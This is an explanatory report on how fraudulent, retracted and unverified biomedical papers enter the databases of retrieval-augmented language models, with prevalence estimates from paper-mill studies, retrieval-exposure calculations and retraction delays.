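# Unverified and fraudulent content in the databases of retrieval-augmented language models

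## What does a retrieval-augmented model look up, and who checks it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Software first searches a retrieval database for documents relevant to the question, then gives them to the model to use in its answer. The database may be a fixed set of scientific papers, a company's own files or an index of the web. Developers use RAG because, without these documents, a model can draw only on its training, which goes out of date, and its answers sometimes contain made-up facts and references.

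In medicine the gain can be large. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, then a common OpenAI model, 500 three-option questions about research findings. It got 36% right on its own, barely better than guessing, and 67% with retrieved passages. The stronger GPT-4 gained about as much on those questions but lost one to three percentage points on three sets of medical examination questions.

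The same design makes the answer depend on the quality of the documents. If a paper in the database reports a trial that never took place, the model can repeat the result and cite the paper correctly. Biomedicine is a good field for studying this problem because its literature is large, publicly indexed and known to contain fraudulent papers, meaning those with fabricated or manipulated data, images, authorship or peer review.

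### One question, step by step

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) ran 200 medical questions through two models, with and without retrieval, and had 18 medical experts grade each stage. They surveyed 29 earlier papers to build a typical system, so theirs is a fair example. One of the questions was "What is the safest amount of Advil to take at one time?" (Advil is a brand of ibuprofen.)

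Before anyone asks a question, the builders choose documents and split them into passages short enough to search and to show to the model. Kim and colleagues added clinical guidelines to a collection that Xiong and colleagues had assembled. That collection treats each of 23.9 million PubMed abstracts as one passage and splits 9,300 articles from StatPearls, a clinical reference work, into about 301,000 passages. Splitting is based on length, and nobody judges the content. An abstract gives a paper's conclusion without the tables and detailed methods in which a careful reader might notice problems. If the journal has retracted the paper, the notice is in a separate record, and the passage won't show it unless the builders copy the information over.

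Next an encoder, a neural network trained for the purpose, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When the question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, and the retriever scores every passage against it. The usual score is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector, p is the passage's, and ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are their lengths. The dot product q · p multiplies the vectors' matching entries and adds up the results. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means no similarity. For example, with vectors of two numbers each, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (5, 0) scores 0.6. Some retrievers use the dot product alone, which gives the same ranking when all the vectors have equal length.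 An older method, BM25, counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

All of these scores measure whether a passage is on the same topic as the question. A made-up trial of ibuprofen doses uses the same vocabulary as a real one, so it can get nearly the same score. The standard tests for comparing retrievers do not catch this either. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* that big test collections such as MS MARCO record only whether a document is on topic. For their own health experiments, they used two collections built around misinformation, in which assessors had also graded correctness and credibility.

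The retriever then returns the k highest-scoring passages, even if the best of them is poor. Kim and colleagues set k at 16, and Xiong and colleagues set it at 32. The experts found only 22% of the 16 passages per question relevant, and for 31% of the questions they found no relevant passages. To count as relevant, a passage had to support at least one statement that a correct answer must contain, which is a stricter standard than similarity. A passage that contradicted the statement did not count as support for it. The experts applied this standard by hand afterward, and nothing in the standard pipeline applies it during a run.

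Finally, the system places the passages in the prompt alongside the question, and the model writes an answer with numbered citations. The model is good at producing fluent text that responds to the question and fits the passages, but less good at choosing among them. GPT-4o, the larger of the two models, cited on average 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer and 1.8 relevant ones. On the Advil question, it answered with retrieval that 400 mg was the safest dose. Kim and colleagues call this an overstatement. They think the likely cause is that several of the retrieved studies, which had other purposes, used 400 mg as the standard single adult dose. Those studies were on the subject, and nothing suggests that anybody faked them.

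A passage can go from the database into the answer without anyone checking whether it is true or whether its journal has retracted it. Any such check has to come from the system's builders or from whoever filled the database.

### What the collections admit

PubMed, the usual starting point, is a search index of abstracts and citations. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs it, counted more than 37 million references there at the end of 2023, about 31 million of them in MEDLINE, its core of selected journals. The library selects whole journals rather than individual papers. According to its *Journal Selection for MEDLINE*, at least two consultants, usually a scientist and a medical librarian, review each journal, generally based on its last two years of articles. The library's examples of what they may consider include whether the journal explains its peer review, whether the data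 support the conclusions, and whether the methods are detailed enough for somebody to repeat the experiment, but not whether the experiment took place.

According to its *Disclaimer*, the National Library of Medicine does not review or judge individual articles. It relies on publishers to find problems and send in corrections and retractions.

PubMed Central (PMC) is the National Library of Medicine's free archive of full texts, and the library's *Journal Selection for PMC* sets out much the same review of journals. But when a funder such as the National Institutes of Health requires its researchers to deposit their papers, PMC takes them even from journals that have not met the library's standards. It also holds some preprints, manuscripts that authors make public before peer review. In 2023 the library put a prominent note on every PMC article page to explain its relationship to the articles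 it archives, as the NLM Technical Bulletin's *Recent Updates Clarifying PubMed Central's Role as an Archive* (2023) reported. A passage extracted from an article's text does not include that note.

Preprint servers check less, and they are open about it. On medRxiv, the main server for health research, staff and software screen submissions for plagiarism and non-scientific content. Volunteer clinicians and other health professionals then consider whether the manuscript is health research with methods and data, and whether posting it could harm the public (medRxiv, 2022). Responsibility for the content rests "solely" with the authors, according to medRxiv. Most preprints are therefore unverified content, text that nobody independent has checked, though plenty of it is true.

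Open scholarly indexes such as OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar gather records from publishers, repositories and other databases. They aim for coverage, so a record there shows little more than that a document exists. The live web has no admission rule, but it can still be useful to a RAG system. In *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026), GPT-3.5 answered 66% of medical examination questions correctly with web search and 67% with a medical collection. On questions about research findings, web search did clearly worse, with 60% correct against 69%. These figures do not measure how many of the retrieved pages were false.

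Most of the journal articles in these collections have passed peer review. medRxiv describes the traditional process: referees look for weaknesses in a paper's assumptions, methods and conclusions, and editors typically publish once they are satisfied that the data presented support the conclusions. This is a useful test of an honest paper, but a person who invents data can make them fit the conclusions, and referees normally work from the manuscript, without the laboratory notebooks or patient files that might expose the fabrication.

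Some fraud also bypasses the referees. A paper mill is a business that produces and sells fabricated or low-quality manuscripts, or places in their author lists. Some mills also handle the submission to the journal, according to a discussion among members of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for journals (COPE, 2020). COPE's 2025 retraction guidelines list fake reviewers among the ways peer review can fail.

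### Five kinds of unreliable content

A database can hold text that is unreliable for quite different reasons, and the reason decides what a curator could hope to detect.

| Content | What is the matter with it | What a PubMed record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | Somebody fabricated or manipulated the data, images, authorship or peer review | Nothing, until the journal acts |
| Retracted | The journal has given notice that readers should not rely on it | The label "Retracted Publication" and a link to the notice |
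| Unverified | Nobody independent has checked it | At most, that it is a preprint |
| Outdated | Later evidence has overtaken it | Sometimes a link to an updated version |
| Honestly mistaken | The authors acted in good faith and were wrong | Nothing, or a link to a correction or retraction |

These overlap, and retraction is the easiest to misread. Publishers retract papers on various grounds, including fabrication and pervasive error, and the National Library of Medicine's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed* states that the library does not distinguish honest error from misconduct in its records. Other grounds have little to do with whether the findings are true. The COPE criteria, as Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* sets them out, include copyright infringement, failure to disclose a major conflict of interest, and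 plagiarism, though a plagiarised paper may be accurate.

Publishers sometimes retract hundreds of papers in one batch after uncovering organised manipulation. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that these batches sometimes include work by uninvolved authors, according to COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir. COPE now recommends that editors offer such authors a fresh review before the retraction notices appear.

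An expression of concern is milder than a retraction. An editor issues one when doubts about a paper are substantial and credible but there is not yet enough evidence to decide whether to correct or retract it. COPE recommends one when an investigation will take some time, such as several months. The investigation may end with a retraction, a correction or no change, and in some cases the expression of concern stays in place. PubMed adds a line to the paper's record pointing to the notice. A RAG system that looks only for the retraction label will treat that paper like any other.

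Fraudulent papers that nobody has caught matter more for RAG, because they have no label and a retriever treats them the same as sound research.

### Real citations and invented ones

Much of the public worry about chatbots and references concerns invented papers, for which a model produces a plausible title, plausible authors and a real journal's name. A reader can usually catch these by searching for the title. That search doesn't expose a fraudulent paper that was actually published, because it finds a genuine record, often in PubMed, that matches the model's citation in every detail.

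Retrieval reduces invented references but does not eliminate them. Kim and colleagues compared each of 1,627 references in the RAG answers with the 16 passages the model had received. About 10% of GPT-4o's references matched none of the passages, and the researchers could not find 13% of those anywhere online. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, 38% matched no passage, and they could not find 77% of those. Overall, roughly 1 in 70 of GPT-4o's references and nearly 3 in 10 of Llama's matched no passage and could not be found online. Both models are old now, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

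The rest of GPT-4o's unmatched references led to sources that could be found online but were not among the passages retrieved for that question. The model most likely produced them from memory.

### Training and retrieval

This is the other route by which a false paper can affect an answer. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, scientific papers included, and the training leaves its mark on the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Sunil, Shravya V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, write the probability of an answer y to a question x, for a model without retrieval, as

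P_θ(y | x)

where θ stands for the parameters. With retrieval it becomes a sum over the retrieved documents d:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, d) · P(d | x)

The second factor, P(d | x), is the weight of each document. It is calculated by rescaling the similarity scores so that they add up to one, and it does not depend on whether d is true. The sum over documents is an idealisation, since the algorithm in the same survey joins the question and the passages into one prompt. The output still depends on the parameters θ, because the same trained model computes P(y | x, d). A fraudulent paper can therefore be one of the documents d, or it can have shaped θ months earlier, or both.

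The simplest way to tell the routes apart is to ask the model the same question with and without retrieval. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, GPT-4o alone classified a blood level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin as normal. With retrieval, it classified the same level as abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25, which did not suit the case. The error very probably came from that passage. A single pair of answers is weak evidence, though, because a model's output varies between runs, and Kim and colleagues had deliberately left some randomness on. Running each version several times makes the comparison much firmer, as does removing only the suspect passage.

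If the false claim appears both with and without retrieval, its source is harder to identify. The model may have learned the claim in training, and the retrieved paper may have added only a citation. Dates sometimes help, because the model cannot have learned the claim in training from a paper that first became public after training ended. It could still have learned the claim from an earlier source or made it up.

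Deleting a fraudulent paper from the retrieval database keeps it out of the passages retrieved for later answers, but doesn't change the model's parameters θ. A model trained on the paper may still repeat its claim without citing a source.

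## How much of the biomedical literature is fabricated?

Nobody has audited the biomedical literature, so there is no direct count of the fraudulent papers in it. Journals have retracted roughly one biomedical paper in 1,100. Researchers who screened papers for features that known fakes share estimate that between under 2% and about 10% are fraudulent, depending on the field and the method. If these estimates are even roughly right, most fraudulent papers are in PubMed without any warning label.

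### What journals have retracted

The Retraction Watch database, the largest public list of retractions, held 73,519 records on 30 October 2026. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) counted 62,735 retracted papers from all fields after excluding corrections and expressions of concern and merging records of the same paper. The database lists a paper mill among the reasons for 11,716 of these retractions. That fits an earlier count by Cheng, Yang and Allen, who found 10,409 up to 2024, according to the abstract in Price's *Journal Article* (2026).

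Retractions peaked in 2023, when 13,210 papers received their first retraction notice. Paper-mill retractions rose from 246 in 2020 to 6,782 in 2023, and much of that increase came from Hindawi journals. After buying Hindawi, Wiley found that paper mills had infiltrated its journals, and over two years it retracted nearly 11,000 suspect papers and closed 19 journals. The peak therefore reflects when Wiley retracted the papers, which had been published earlier.

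The numbers are smaller for biomedicine alone. Mohasel Arjomandi matched the list to an open citation database with 31.5 million biomedical records and found that 27,567 of them, or about 0.09%, were retracted journal papers.

The retraction rate is far too low to be a measure of fraud. Retraction is slow, and biomedical papers retracted after January 2024 had been published a median of about 2.7 years earlier. Most suspect papers are never retracted. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) gathered 32,786 papers that specialists had linked to paper mills. They found 29,956 of these in the OpenAlex index, and journals had retracted 28.7% of those. On current trends, they expect the final figure to be around 25%. They also looked at 2,213 papers that readers had caught sharing images with other papers,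 which implies that the experiments did not happen as described. Journals had retracted only 34% of them.

Retraction rates depend on the journal and on what its publisher can prove. Among papers on long non-coding RNAs, a popular topic in molecular biology, Richardson and colleagues found that some journals had retracted more than 10% and others almost none. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology, compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records centred on computer science, and fewer than 2% involved direct authorship misconduct. Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026) explains that this low share doesn't show that sold authorship is rare, because the sales happen in private conversations and leave no clear trace in the paper. Sokolov describes the current retraction rate, about two papers per 1,000 each year, as a measure of "cleanup".

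The retraction count also includes papers withdrawn for honest mistakes. In *Fake publications in biomedical science*, Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly a third of all retractions listed by Retraction Watch up to 2024 to such mistakes. The proportion was much lower in biomedicine in 2023, with 622 retractions for honest mistakes and 5,671 for other reasons, presumably because that year's mass retractions added to the latter.

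### Screening 2.6 million cancer papers

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) is the largest attempt to look for fabricated papers beyond those already retracted. The researchers hypothesised that paper mills write from templates, swapping one gene or tumour for another, and that the templates leave traces in titles and abstracts. They trained BERT, an early, small language model, to recognise those traces.

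The researchers took 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted and Retraction Watch had tagged as paper-mill products. They needed an equal number of genuine papers for comparison. Nobody can certify thousands of papers as genuine, so they chose ones that seemed unlikely to be fake. A third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no paper-mill retractions on record. Another third came from four leading journals, including *Cell*. Highly cited papers from Taiwan made up 28%, and papers by Chinese institutions in the same four journals made up the remaining 5%. The researchers then dropped any comparison paper that had drawn a complaint on PubPeer, a website where readers post concerns about published work.

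The classifier estimates the probability that each sentence in a paper's title and abstract came from a paper mill, then averages these probabilities. It flags the paper if the average passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to keep false alarms rare.

The researchers tested the classifier on 551 papers held back from training. It flagged 239 of the 276 retracted mill papers, a sensitivity of 87%, and did not flag 263 of the 275 controls, a specificity of 96%. A larger test used 3,100 new controls and 3,094 suspected mill papers that volunteer investigators had listed after finding manipulated images in them. Sensitivity was again 87%, and specificity was 99%. A third test did not depend on anyone's label. Other researchers had identified 873 cancer papers that named wrong or unverifiable gene sequences or cell lines, errors that appear in mill papers but also in honest ones.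 The classifier flagged 72% of these papers without access to that information.

The researchers then ran the classifier on 2,647,471 original cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The yearly share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited, it flagged 12% of the papers from 2022. High citation counts don't reliably indicate that a paper is genuine either. According to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), a later study of more than 33,000 cancer articles found that paper mills had inflated the citations of thousands of them, and that the suspect papers had many citations but few readers.

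### Correcting the share

The 9.87% is a share of flags, and some flags are wrong while some mill papers escape. If p is the true share of mill papers, s the sensitivity and a the false-positive rate (one minus the specificity), then the flagged share f is

f = s·p + a·(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

With the error rates from the smaller test, p = (0.0987 − 0.0436) / (0.8659 − 0.0436) = 6.7%. With those from the larger test, p = (0.0987 − 0.0087) / (0.8720 − 0.0087) = 10.4%. Sensitivity was nearly the same in both, so almost all of the difference comes from the false-positive rate. The smaller test's rate is imprecise because it is based on only 12 mistakes in 275, while the larger test's is based on 27 mistakes. A standard 95% interval for the smaller test's rate runs from about 2.5% to 7.5%, which would put the corrected share anywhere from 3% to 9%. The interval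 in the BMJ paper, 9.83% to 9.90%, is much narrower because it leaves out the classifier's errors.

The lower false-positive rate seems more likely. The classifier flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s and 2% of American papers from the whole period, so it can hardly be flagging 4% of honest papers everywhere. It may still flag a much larger share of them in some places.

The same numbers give the precision, the share of flagged papers that come from mills. Scancar and colleagues estimated it at about 70%, assuming that 10% of cancer papers are mill products. With the specificity they used, however, 12.6% of papers would have been flagged if the true share were 10%. The observed flag rate of 9.87% implies a true share of 6.7% and a precision of 59%. With the error rates from the larger test, the precision is 92%.

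### Is the classifier detecting fraud or a style of English?

Nobody has examined the 261,245 flagged papers one by one, and resemblance to retracted papers does not prove fraud. Scancar and colleagues say that a flagged paper may be original work that a mill copied, may have imitated a mill's paper, or may have been flagged by mistake. QUT (2026), the Australian university where one of them works, stressed that the flags are not confirmed fraud. An accompanying editorial by Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina welcomed the study but, in the extracts given by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *BMJ: AI for detecting paper mills*, said only that large-scale detection "might be feasible". The training labels are also uncertain, because the paper-mill tag records how Retraction Watch's staff read a publisher's notice, and publishers investigate with varying care.

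The more serious worry is bias against Chinese scientists. Most known paper-mill papers have Chinese authors, so a classifier could learn to flag honest work because it is written in the English that Chinese scientists tend to use. Of the 261,245 flagged papers, 177,907 came from Chinese institutions. These made up 36% of all Chinese cancer papers in the collection.

Scancar and colleagues argue that the classifier is not biased against Chinese authors' English. It wrongly flagged only 39 of 3,375 control papers, and Chinese papers made up 90% of the paper-mill papers it missed but only 47% of the test papers. They reason that a biased classifier would tend to wrongly flag Chinese papers rather than miss them.

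This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 47% covers mill papers and controls together, and few of the controls were Chinese, so about nine in ten of the mill papers must have been. Chance alone would then produce a figure of nine in ten among the missed papers. The low number of false positives doesn't settle the question either, because the controls included almost no ordinary papers from Chinese hospitals and universities, which are the ones at risk of being wrongly flagged. The Taiwanese papers are a better safeguard, because their authors also mostly speak Mandarin and the classifier was trained to pass them, though highly cited papers like these may be better edited than most. A test on a large set of Chinese papers whose data somebody has checked would settle the question, and Scancar and colleagues suggest manually checking more Chinese publications.

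Outside China, the classifier flagged 83,338 of about 2.15 million papers, or 3.9%. Correcting for the error rates found in the larger test lowers this to 3.5%. So even if every flag on a Chinese paper were wrong, mill papers would still make up nearly 3% of the cancer literature. This assumes that the classifier wrongly flags honest papers from Iran or Egypt at the same rate as those from Norway, which nobody has shown. A range of 3% to 10% seems fair for cancer research, and the true figure is probably above 3%.

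The classifier could also be missing many paper-mill articles. It finds templates like those in its training set, so it may not detect articles from a mill that uses new templates or has a chatbot write each abstract from scratch. The study also left out reviews and clinical trials, the documents that matter most for a system that answers patients' questions. Scancar and colleagues think these would need their own models.

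### Estimates for biomedicine as a whole

Cancer research probably has a higher rate of fabrication than average, because its researchers are under heavy pressure to publish and some of its common laboratory results are easy to fake. Scancar and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 3% for biology and medicine together. *Estimating scientific coherence using population-level indicators and research production data*, which uses publication counts that paper mills could inflate, cites a range of 1.5% to 5% for the world's literature in all fields.

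Sabel and colleagues arrived at a higher figure without reading the text of papers at all. Their rule gives a paper one point each for a corresponding author with a private email address, a hospital affiliation, an institution with few publications, and a country with at least 20 paper-mill retractions. It takes a point away for some other features, such as an institution with more than 1,000 publications, and flags any paper that scores above two. On 400 known fakes and 400 presumed genuine papers, the rule caught 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11.5% of the rest. It then flagged 16.3% of 1,000 papers from 2023. The correction is the same as before:

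p = (0.163 − 0.115) / (0.94 − 0.115) = 5.8%

At this rate, about 107,800 of that year's 1.86 million biomedical papers would be fake, which is 19 times the number of biomedical retractions in 2023 for reasons other than honest mistakes. Only a third of the flagged papers would actually be fake.

The 5.8% estimate is sensitive to error because it depends on a small difference between two larger numbers. If the rule wrongly flagged 14% of honest papers in 2023 instead of 11.5%, the estimate would drop by half, to 2.9%. The rate could easily be that high. The genuine papers in the test dated from 2000 and 2010, when Sabel and colleagues thought fraud was rarer, and a simpler version of the rule had flagged 1% of the papers from 2000 but 8% of those from 2010. Either honest papers had changed or some of the later ones were fake, and either way 11.5% is not a safe figure for 2023. The country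 criterion also counts against every honest researcher in seven countries, including China and India. Sabel and colleagues, however, expect the real number of fakes to be higher than their estimate.

All these figures concern paper mills, but individual scientists also commit fraud. Richardson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 20,000 papers from 1995 to 2014. It found inappropriately duplicated images in 3.8% of them, and at least half of those cases suggested deliberate manipulation. However, a mill paper's conclusions are not always false. Some mills sell authorship of low-quality but real work, and an invented experiment on a well-studied gene may happen to report the right result. The share of mill papers is therefore only a rough guide to the share of false claims.

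### How fast the problem is growing

Richardson and colleagues found that the number of suspected mill papers had been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers and about every 15 years for all scientific papers. If mill papers and the total literature kept growing at these rates, the share of mill papers would double about every 20 months, and a field that began with 1% would consist entirely of mill papers after 11 years. The 1.5-year doubling time therefore describes a period of rapid expansion that cannot last.

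The trend may also partly reflect changes in how hard people look for fraud. Richardson and colleagues concede that such changes could produce a false trend, and that large-scale fraud may have existed all along unnoticed. The BMJ study is less exposed to this problem because it applied one classifier to every year. The share of papers it flagged grew about fifteenfold in some twenty years, doubling roughly every five. That is much slower than the growth Richardson and colleagues report, but still much faster than the growth of the literature as a whole. However, the classifier's training papers came mostly from 2013 to 2023, so it may miss older templates and understate fabrication in the early years.

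The number of flagged papers fell slightly after 2022. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible reasons: publishers' countermeasures, new templates since the arrival of generative AI, and delays in PubMed's listing of recent papers. Only the first would mean that fewer fabricated papers were being published, and the data cannot show which reasons apply.

### The chance of retrieving a fraudulent paper

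A small share of bad papers can still affect many answers, because a RAG system retrieves several passages for each question. Suppose that each passage independently has a probability p of coming from a fraudulent paper. All k passages are then sound with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one bad passage is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With ten passages and p = 2%, this is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. The table gives results for other values, including the 16 and 32 passages that Kim and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues used in their experiments.

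| Assumed share of bad passages | 10 passages | 16 passages | 32 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (retracted biomedical papers) | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 2% (toward the low end of the mill estimates) | 18% | 28% | 48% |
| 5.8% (Sabel and colleagues, biomedicine in 2023) | 45% | 62% | 85% |
| 9.87% (flagged by Scancar and colleagues, cancer) | 65% | 81% | 96% |

The last row uses the uncorrected share of flags. At the lower corrected value of 6.7%, the chance with ten passages is 50%. A database with few papers labeled as retracted, as in the first row, could therefore still supply a fraudulent passage for half of all questions about cancer.

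A retriever selects passages on the same subject, and fraudulent papers are concentrated in certain subjects, so the formula is wrong to treat passages as independent draws from the whole database. Scancar and colleagues' classifier flagged 22% of papers on gastric cancer and 20% on liver cancer, but under 2% in epidemiology and health systems research. Richardson and colleagues compared neighbouring topics in RNA biology. The correction rate was 1.5% to 2.5% in every topic, which suggests that readers checked them about equally, but the retraction rate ranged from about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to peaks of about 4% for long non-coding RNAs and for microRNAs in cancer.

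In an invented example of clustering, a tenth of all questions fall in subjects where 20% of passages are bad, and the rest fall in subjects with none, so the average is still 2%. The chance of at least one bad passage among ten is 89% for questions in the bad subjects and zero for the others. Overall it is 8.9%, about half of what the formula gives. However, the overall chance of three or more bad passages among the ten rises from 0.09% to 3.2%. Clustering therefore exposes fewer answers to bad passages, but the exposed answers may draw on several fraudulent papers that appear to confirm one another.

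Paper-mill papers may cluster by more than topic. Mohasel Arjomandi sorted papers into communities that cite one another, and compared retracted papers with others from the same journal and year. Two retracted mill papers were 1.5 to 1.7 times as likely to share a community as two comparison papers, while two other retracted papers were only about 5% more likely to. Papers built on the same template also have similar abstracts, and similar abstracts get similar vectors. A question that retrieves one of these papers should therefore tend to retrieve others from the same template, though none of these studies tested a retriever.

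The exposure for a given question can therefore be far above or below the average. If 22% of the passages on gastric cancer are bad, ten of them will include at least one bad passage 92% of the time. Correcting for the classifier's errors hardly matters here, since the corrected share is 22% to 25%. A question about the safe dose of a common painkiller draws on trials, guidelines and reference works, for which nobody has produced a comparable estimate.

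## How do false papers enter a retrieval database, and why do they stay?

False papers mostly enter a retrieval database the same way sound ones do. A journal or preprint server publishes the paper, an index or archive copies it, and the builders of the database copy the index. The paper stays because these copies do not change when the journal retracts it, and because the retraction notice is usually stored separately from the text the retriever searches.

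### Journals

Many retracted papers first appeared in special issues, which collect papers on one theme and are often put together by a guest editor. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* covers 335 retracted articles about AI, at least 273 of which (82% of those with a known place of publication) appeared in special issues. Nearly half of the retractions date from 2023, the year of the mass retractions at Hindawi, so the figure may reflect that episode more than publishing in general.

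Retraction rates vary widely across publishers. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, calculated that Hindawi had retracted 320 of every 10,000 papers it published, and Elsevier 4. The recorded reasons include concerns about peer review for 77% of Hindawi's retractions, and compromised peer review for 90% of those at IOS Press, a smaller publisher. Elsevier's low rate could mean that fewer bad papers got in or that Elsevier retracts less readily, and the counts don't show which. An archive that copies papers from all these publishers passes them on without any sign of these differences.

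Editors stop some fake papers. In 2018 Jana Christopher, who worked for the biochemistry publisher FEBS Press, reported groups of submitted manuscripts whose Western blots, images used to identify proteins, looked as if somebody had pasted them together from one stock of pictures. FEBS Press rejected all of them, according to *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*. But rejections are private, so a paper mill can send the same manuscript to another journal.

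### Preprints and the pressure of volume

Preprint servers screen papers only lightly, and the number of submissions now strains even that screening. The clearest figures come from arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, which also carries some quantitative biology. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), the server's own announcement, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total doubled in eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

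On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap and says arXiv had managed without one because people could produce independent papers only so fast, so the volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded that pace. AI tools have put in doubt whether that practical limit on writing speed still holds.

The cap did not reduce total submissions in its first month, though one month is too short to judge the policy. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put October's submissions at about 42,000. The blogger telescoper (2026) had expected large collaborations to get round the cap by having different co-authors submit, because it applies only to the person who uploads the paper.

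A cap on quantity does not check whether a paper is true, and arXiv does not claim to check this. Its stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, as a researcher pointed out in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026). The Decoder reported that arXiv now relies on peer review elsewhere for review and position papers in computer science, because it lacks the resources to check them thoroughly. That leaves the checking to journals and conferences, some of which paper mills already deceive.

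The growth in preprints leaves moderators less time for each paper and gives retrievers more unchecked text to select from. None of these figures measures how many preprints are false, since honest authors who write faster with AI also add to the total.

### Search engines and uploaded files

Aggregators spread whatever journals and preprint servers have accepted. CORE, one of the largest, gathers papers from more than 14,500 repositories and from archives such as arXiv and PubMed Central. By May 2025 it held 49.2 million full texts, according to *SHARE* (2026). Google Scholar, which indexes scholarly documents from across the web, has listed papers fabricated with GPT models. Oppenlaender credits this finding to Haider and colleagues.

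One RAG system can use several of these routes at once. OpenScholar (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), which answers scientific questions, searches a fixed database of 45 million open-access papers. It also retrieves the ten most-cited papers on each keyword from the Semantic Scholar index and the top ten results of a web search restricted to academic sites. A fraudulent paper can become a candidate through any one of these routes.

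OpenScholar also raises a passage's score if its source paper is often cited. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before the retraction year, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. Ranking by citations would therefore have favoured them slightly.

Finally, users can add false papers themselves. Many tools let people upload PDFs, and companies fill whole databases with files that employees saved years ago. A copy downloaded before the journal retracted the paper does not show the retraction. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Tay uploaded such a copy to Google's NotebookLM and to two chatbots running OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them warned that the paper was retracted.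 The only clue in the file was a small "Check for Updates" button, which a person could click.

Tay then uploaded the publisher's current version, with RETRACTED stamped in bold across the page, and again got no warning unless he asked directly whether the paper was retracted. Both chatbot models are old now, and newer ones may read such stamps better. But if the file has no stamp, even a newer model has to look the paper up elsewhere to detect the retraction.

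### The wait for a retraction

An index can't flag a paper as retracted until the journal retracts it, which often takes years. Oppenlaender compared ten publishers and found that the median delay before retraction ranged from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society whose retractions are nearly all conference papers, to 1,568 days (4.3 years) at PLoS. The median was 480 days at Hindawi, 558 at Elsevier, 643 at Springer Nature and 940 at Wiley.

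Studies of single medical fields give similar figures. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* reports a median time to retraction of 1.6 years, and *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports 2.2 years. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports a median of 18 months, with 31% of retractions taking more than three years. In rheumatology, the delay has not shortened significantly since the 2000s, although journals now retract far more papers.

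Retraction usually takes longer for misconduct than for honest error. In rheumatology, the median time to retraction was 18 months for misconduct and 13 months for data errors. In nursing, retraction was faster for misconduct, averaging 1.4 years compared with 2.3 years for honest errors. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* attributes this to the mass retractions of 2023, mostly of papers published only the year before.

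These delays probably understate the wait for recent papers, because they cover only papers that journals have already retracted. They exclude a 2024 paper that a journal will retract in 2030, and the many suspect papers that journals never retract.

### Frozen snapshots and stray copies

Splitting millions of papers into passages and computing a vector for each passage takes time and money, so builders often do it once and keep the result. That database starts to go out of date immediately, even if the builders removed every paper that had already been retracted.

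Mohasel Arjomandi tracked 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023 that had no retraction notice by 31 January 2024. By 30 October 2026, journals had retracted 4,323 of them, or about 130 a month. A database of these papers would have contained no retracted papers on the first date, but if nobody had updated it since, it would now contain all 4,323 without a flag. If its builders had last updated it four months earlier, just before the largest wave of Hindawi retractions, the number would be 7,578.

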